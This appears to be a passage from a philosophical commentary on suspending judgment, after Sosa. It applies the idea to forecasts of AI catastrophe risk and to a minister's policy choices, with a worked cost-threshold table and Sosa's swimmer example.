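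The paper proposes assessing a suspension of judgment by the method the person used. Suppose a man asks his neighbour whether there is traffic on a bridge, and suspends judgment whenever she answers shyly. If she is often shy when she is right, his method loses him many correct answers, so both the method and his suspensions are poor. We can assess him this way without assuming that he thought about his own competence.

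The same approach works for a forecaster who suspends judgment on every question about AI where nobody can check her competence. Suppose there are 40 such questions and she would answer 24 correctly. By suspending, she avoids 16 errors and gives up 24 correct answers. If an error is as bad as a correct answer is good, she should answer. If an error is twice as bad, answering has a net value of 24 − 2 × 16 = −8, so she should suspend. But nobody knows that she would get 24 right. So although under the simpler model she has no duty to think about her own competence, anyone who wants to say whether she was right to suspend still has to estimate it.

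The paper is persuasive about everyday judgments, since a person who looks out of the window and judges that it is raining is thinking about the rain. Sosa's description fits better when people disagree about a hard question, because a careful person will then ask whether she is in a position to answer it. This is consistent with the paper's account, which allows that we may criticise a detective for naming the murderer too soon. The two accounts therefore lead to mostly the same advice for judgments about AI risk.

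### Suspending judgment while holding a probability

Someone who suspends judgment about whether people will lose control of AI can still have a degree of confidence about it. Carter gives the example of a fair coin that has landed under a cover. You should be 50 percent confident that it shows heads, but you shouldn't believe that it does. Sosa also says that the kind of judgment he is discussing is not just a high degree of confidence. So a forecaster can put the risk at 10 percent without judging either that people will lose control or that they won't.

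Her 10 percent can still be criticized. It may rest on very little knowledge, whereas a person's 50 percent for the coin rests on excellent knowledge of how coins behave. And if she tells a minister that the risk *is* 10 percent, she is judging what the evidence supports, so Sosa's rule applies. If she is only reporting how worried she feels, she is not claiming to be competent. Listeners often can't tell which a forecaster means, so it would help if she told them.

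People can act on a probability without settling the question it is about, and sometimes without settling the probability either. In an invented example, a precaution would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. If the risk without the precaution is p, the precaution saves 500 × p units on average, so it is worth taking if it costs less than that. The table compares the two median estimates from the 2022 tournament, treating them as estimates of p.

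| Cost of the precaution | Worth buying if the risk is above | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.2% | Buy | Buy |
| 5 units | 1% | Don't buy | Buy |
| 20 units | 4% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

A minister can choose a cheap precaution and reject an expensive one without deciding whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. She needs to take a side only on a precaution whose cost falls between the two. Choosing the cheap precaution does rely on the claim that the risk is above 0.2 percent, and someone might be competent to judge that without being competent to give an exact figure. But this is still a claim about the risk, and the superforecasters who were best at predicting their peers' forecasts put the risk at 0.088 percent, which would make even the cheap precaution too expensive.

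### Not swimming in circles

Sometimes people have to choose without anything like a probability to guide them. Sosa's swimmer, for example, must pick one of 360 directions, because he will tire and drown if he treads water. So he acts as if land lies in the direction he has picked, without having to judge that it does.

If land is within reach in 60 of the 360 directions, the swimmer has a one in six chance of reaching it by swimming straight and no chance by swimming in circles. Sosa therefore calls his success slightly apt if he reaches land. Buhr and colleagues prefer to assess the parts of what he did separately. He deserves credit for swimming skilfully and for his decision to try for the shore, but he found the right direction by pure luck. Their description is clearer and doesn't stretch the word "apt" to cover a guess.

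Like the swimmer, governments can't avoid choosing. Leaving AI companies alone while waiting for better forecasts is also a policy, and its results may be good or bad. A minister who suspends judgment about whether people will lose control of AI must still decide what to do in the meantime. If her policy turns out well, she may deserve credit for carrying it out skilfully even if she chose it by luck.

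The minister also has some advantages over the swimmer. She may be able to find steps that would help whichever forecast is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, or steps that she could reverse if they proved mistaken. And she can fund research that might show which forecast is right. But she needs to keep to a policy long enough for it to work, because a government that changes direction with every new forecast could spend all its effort and make no progress. She can be competent to judge this even if nobody is competent to tell her which forecast is true.
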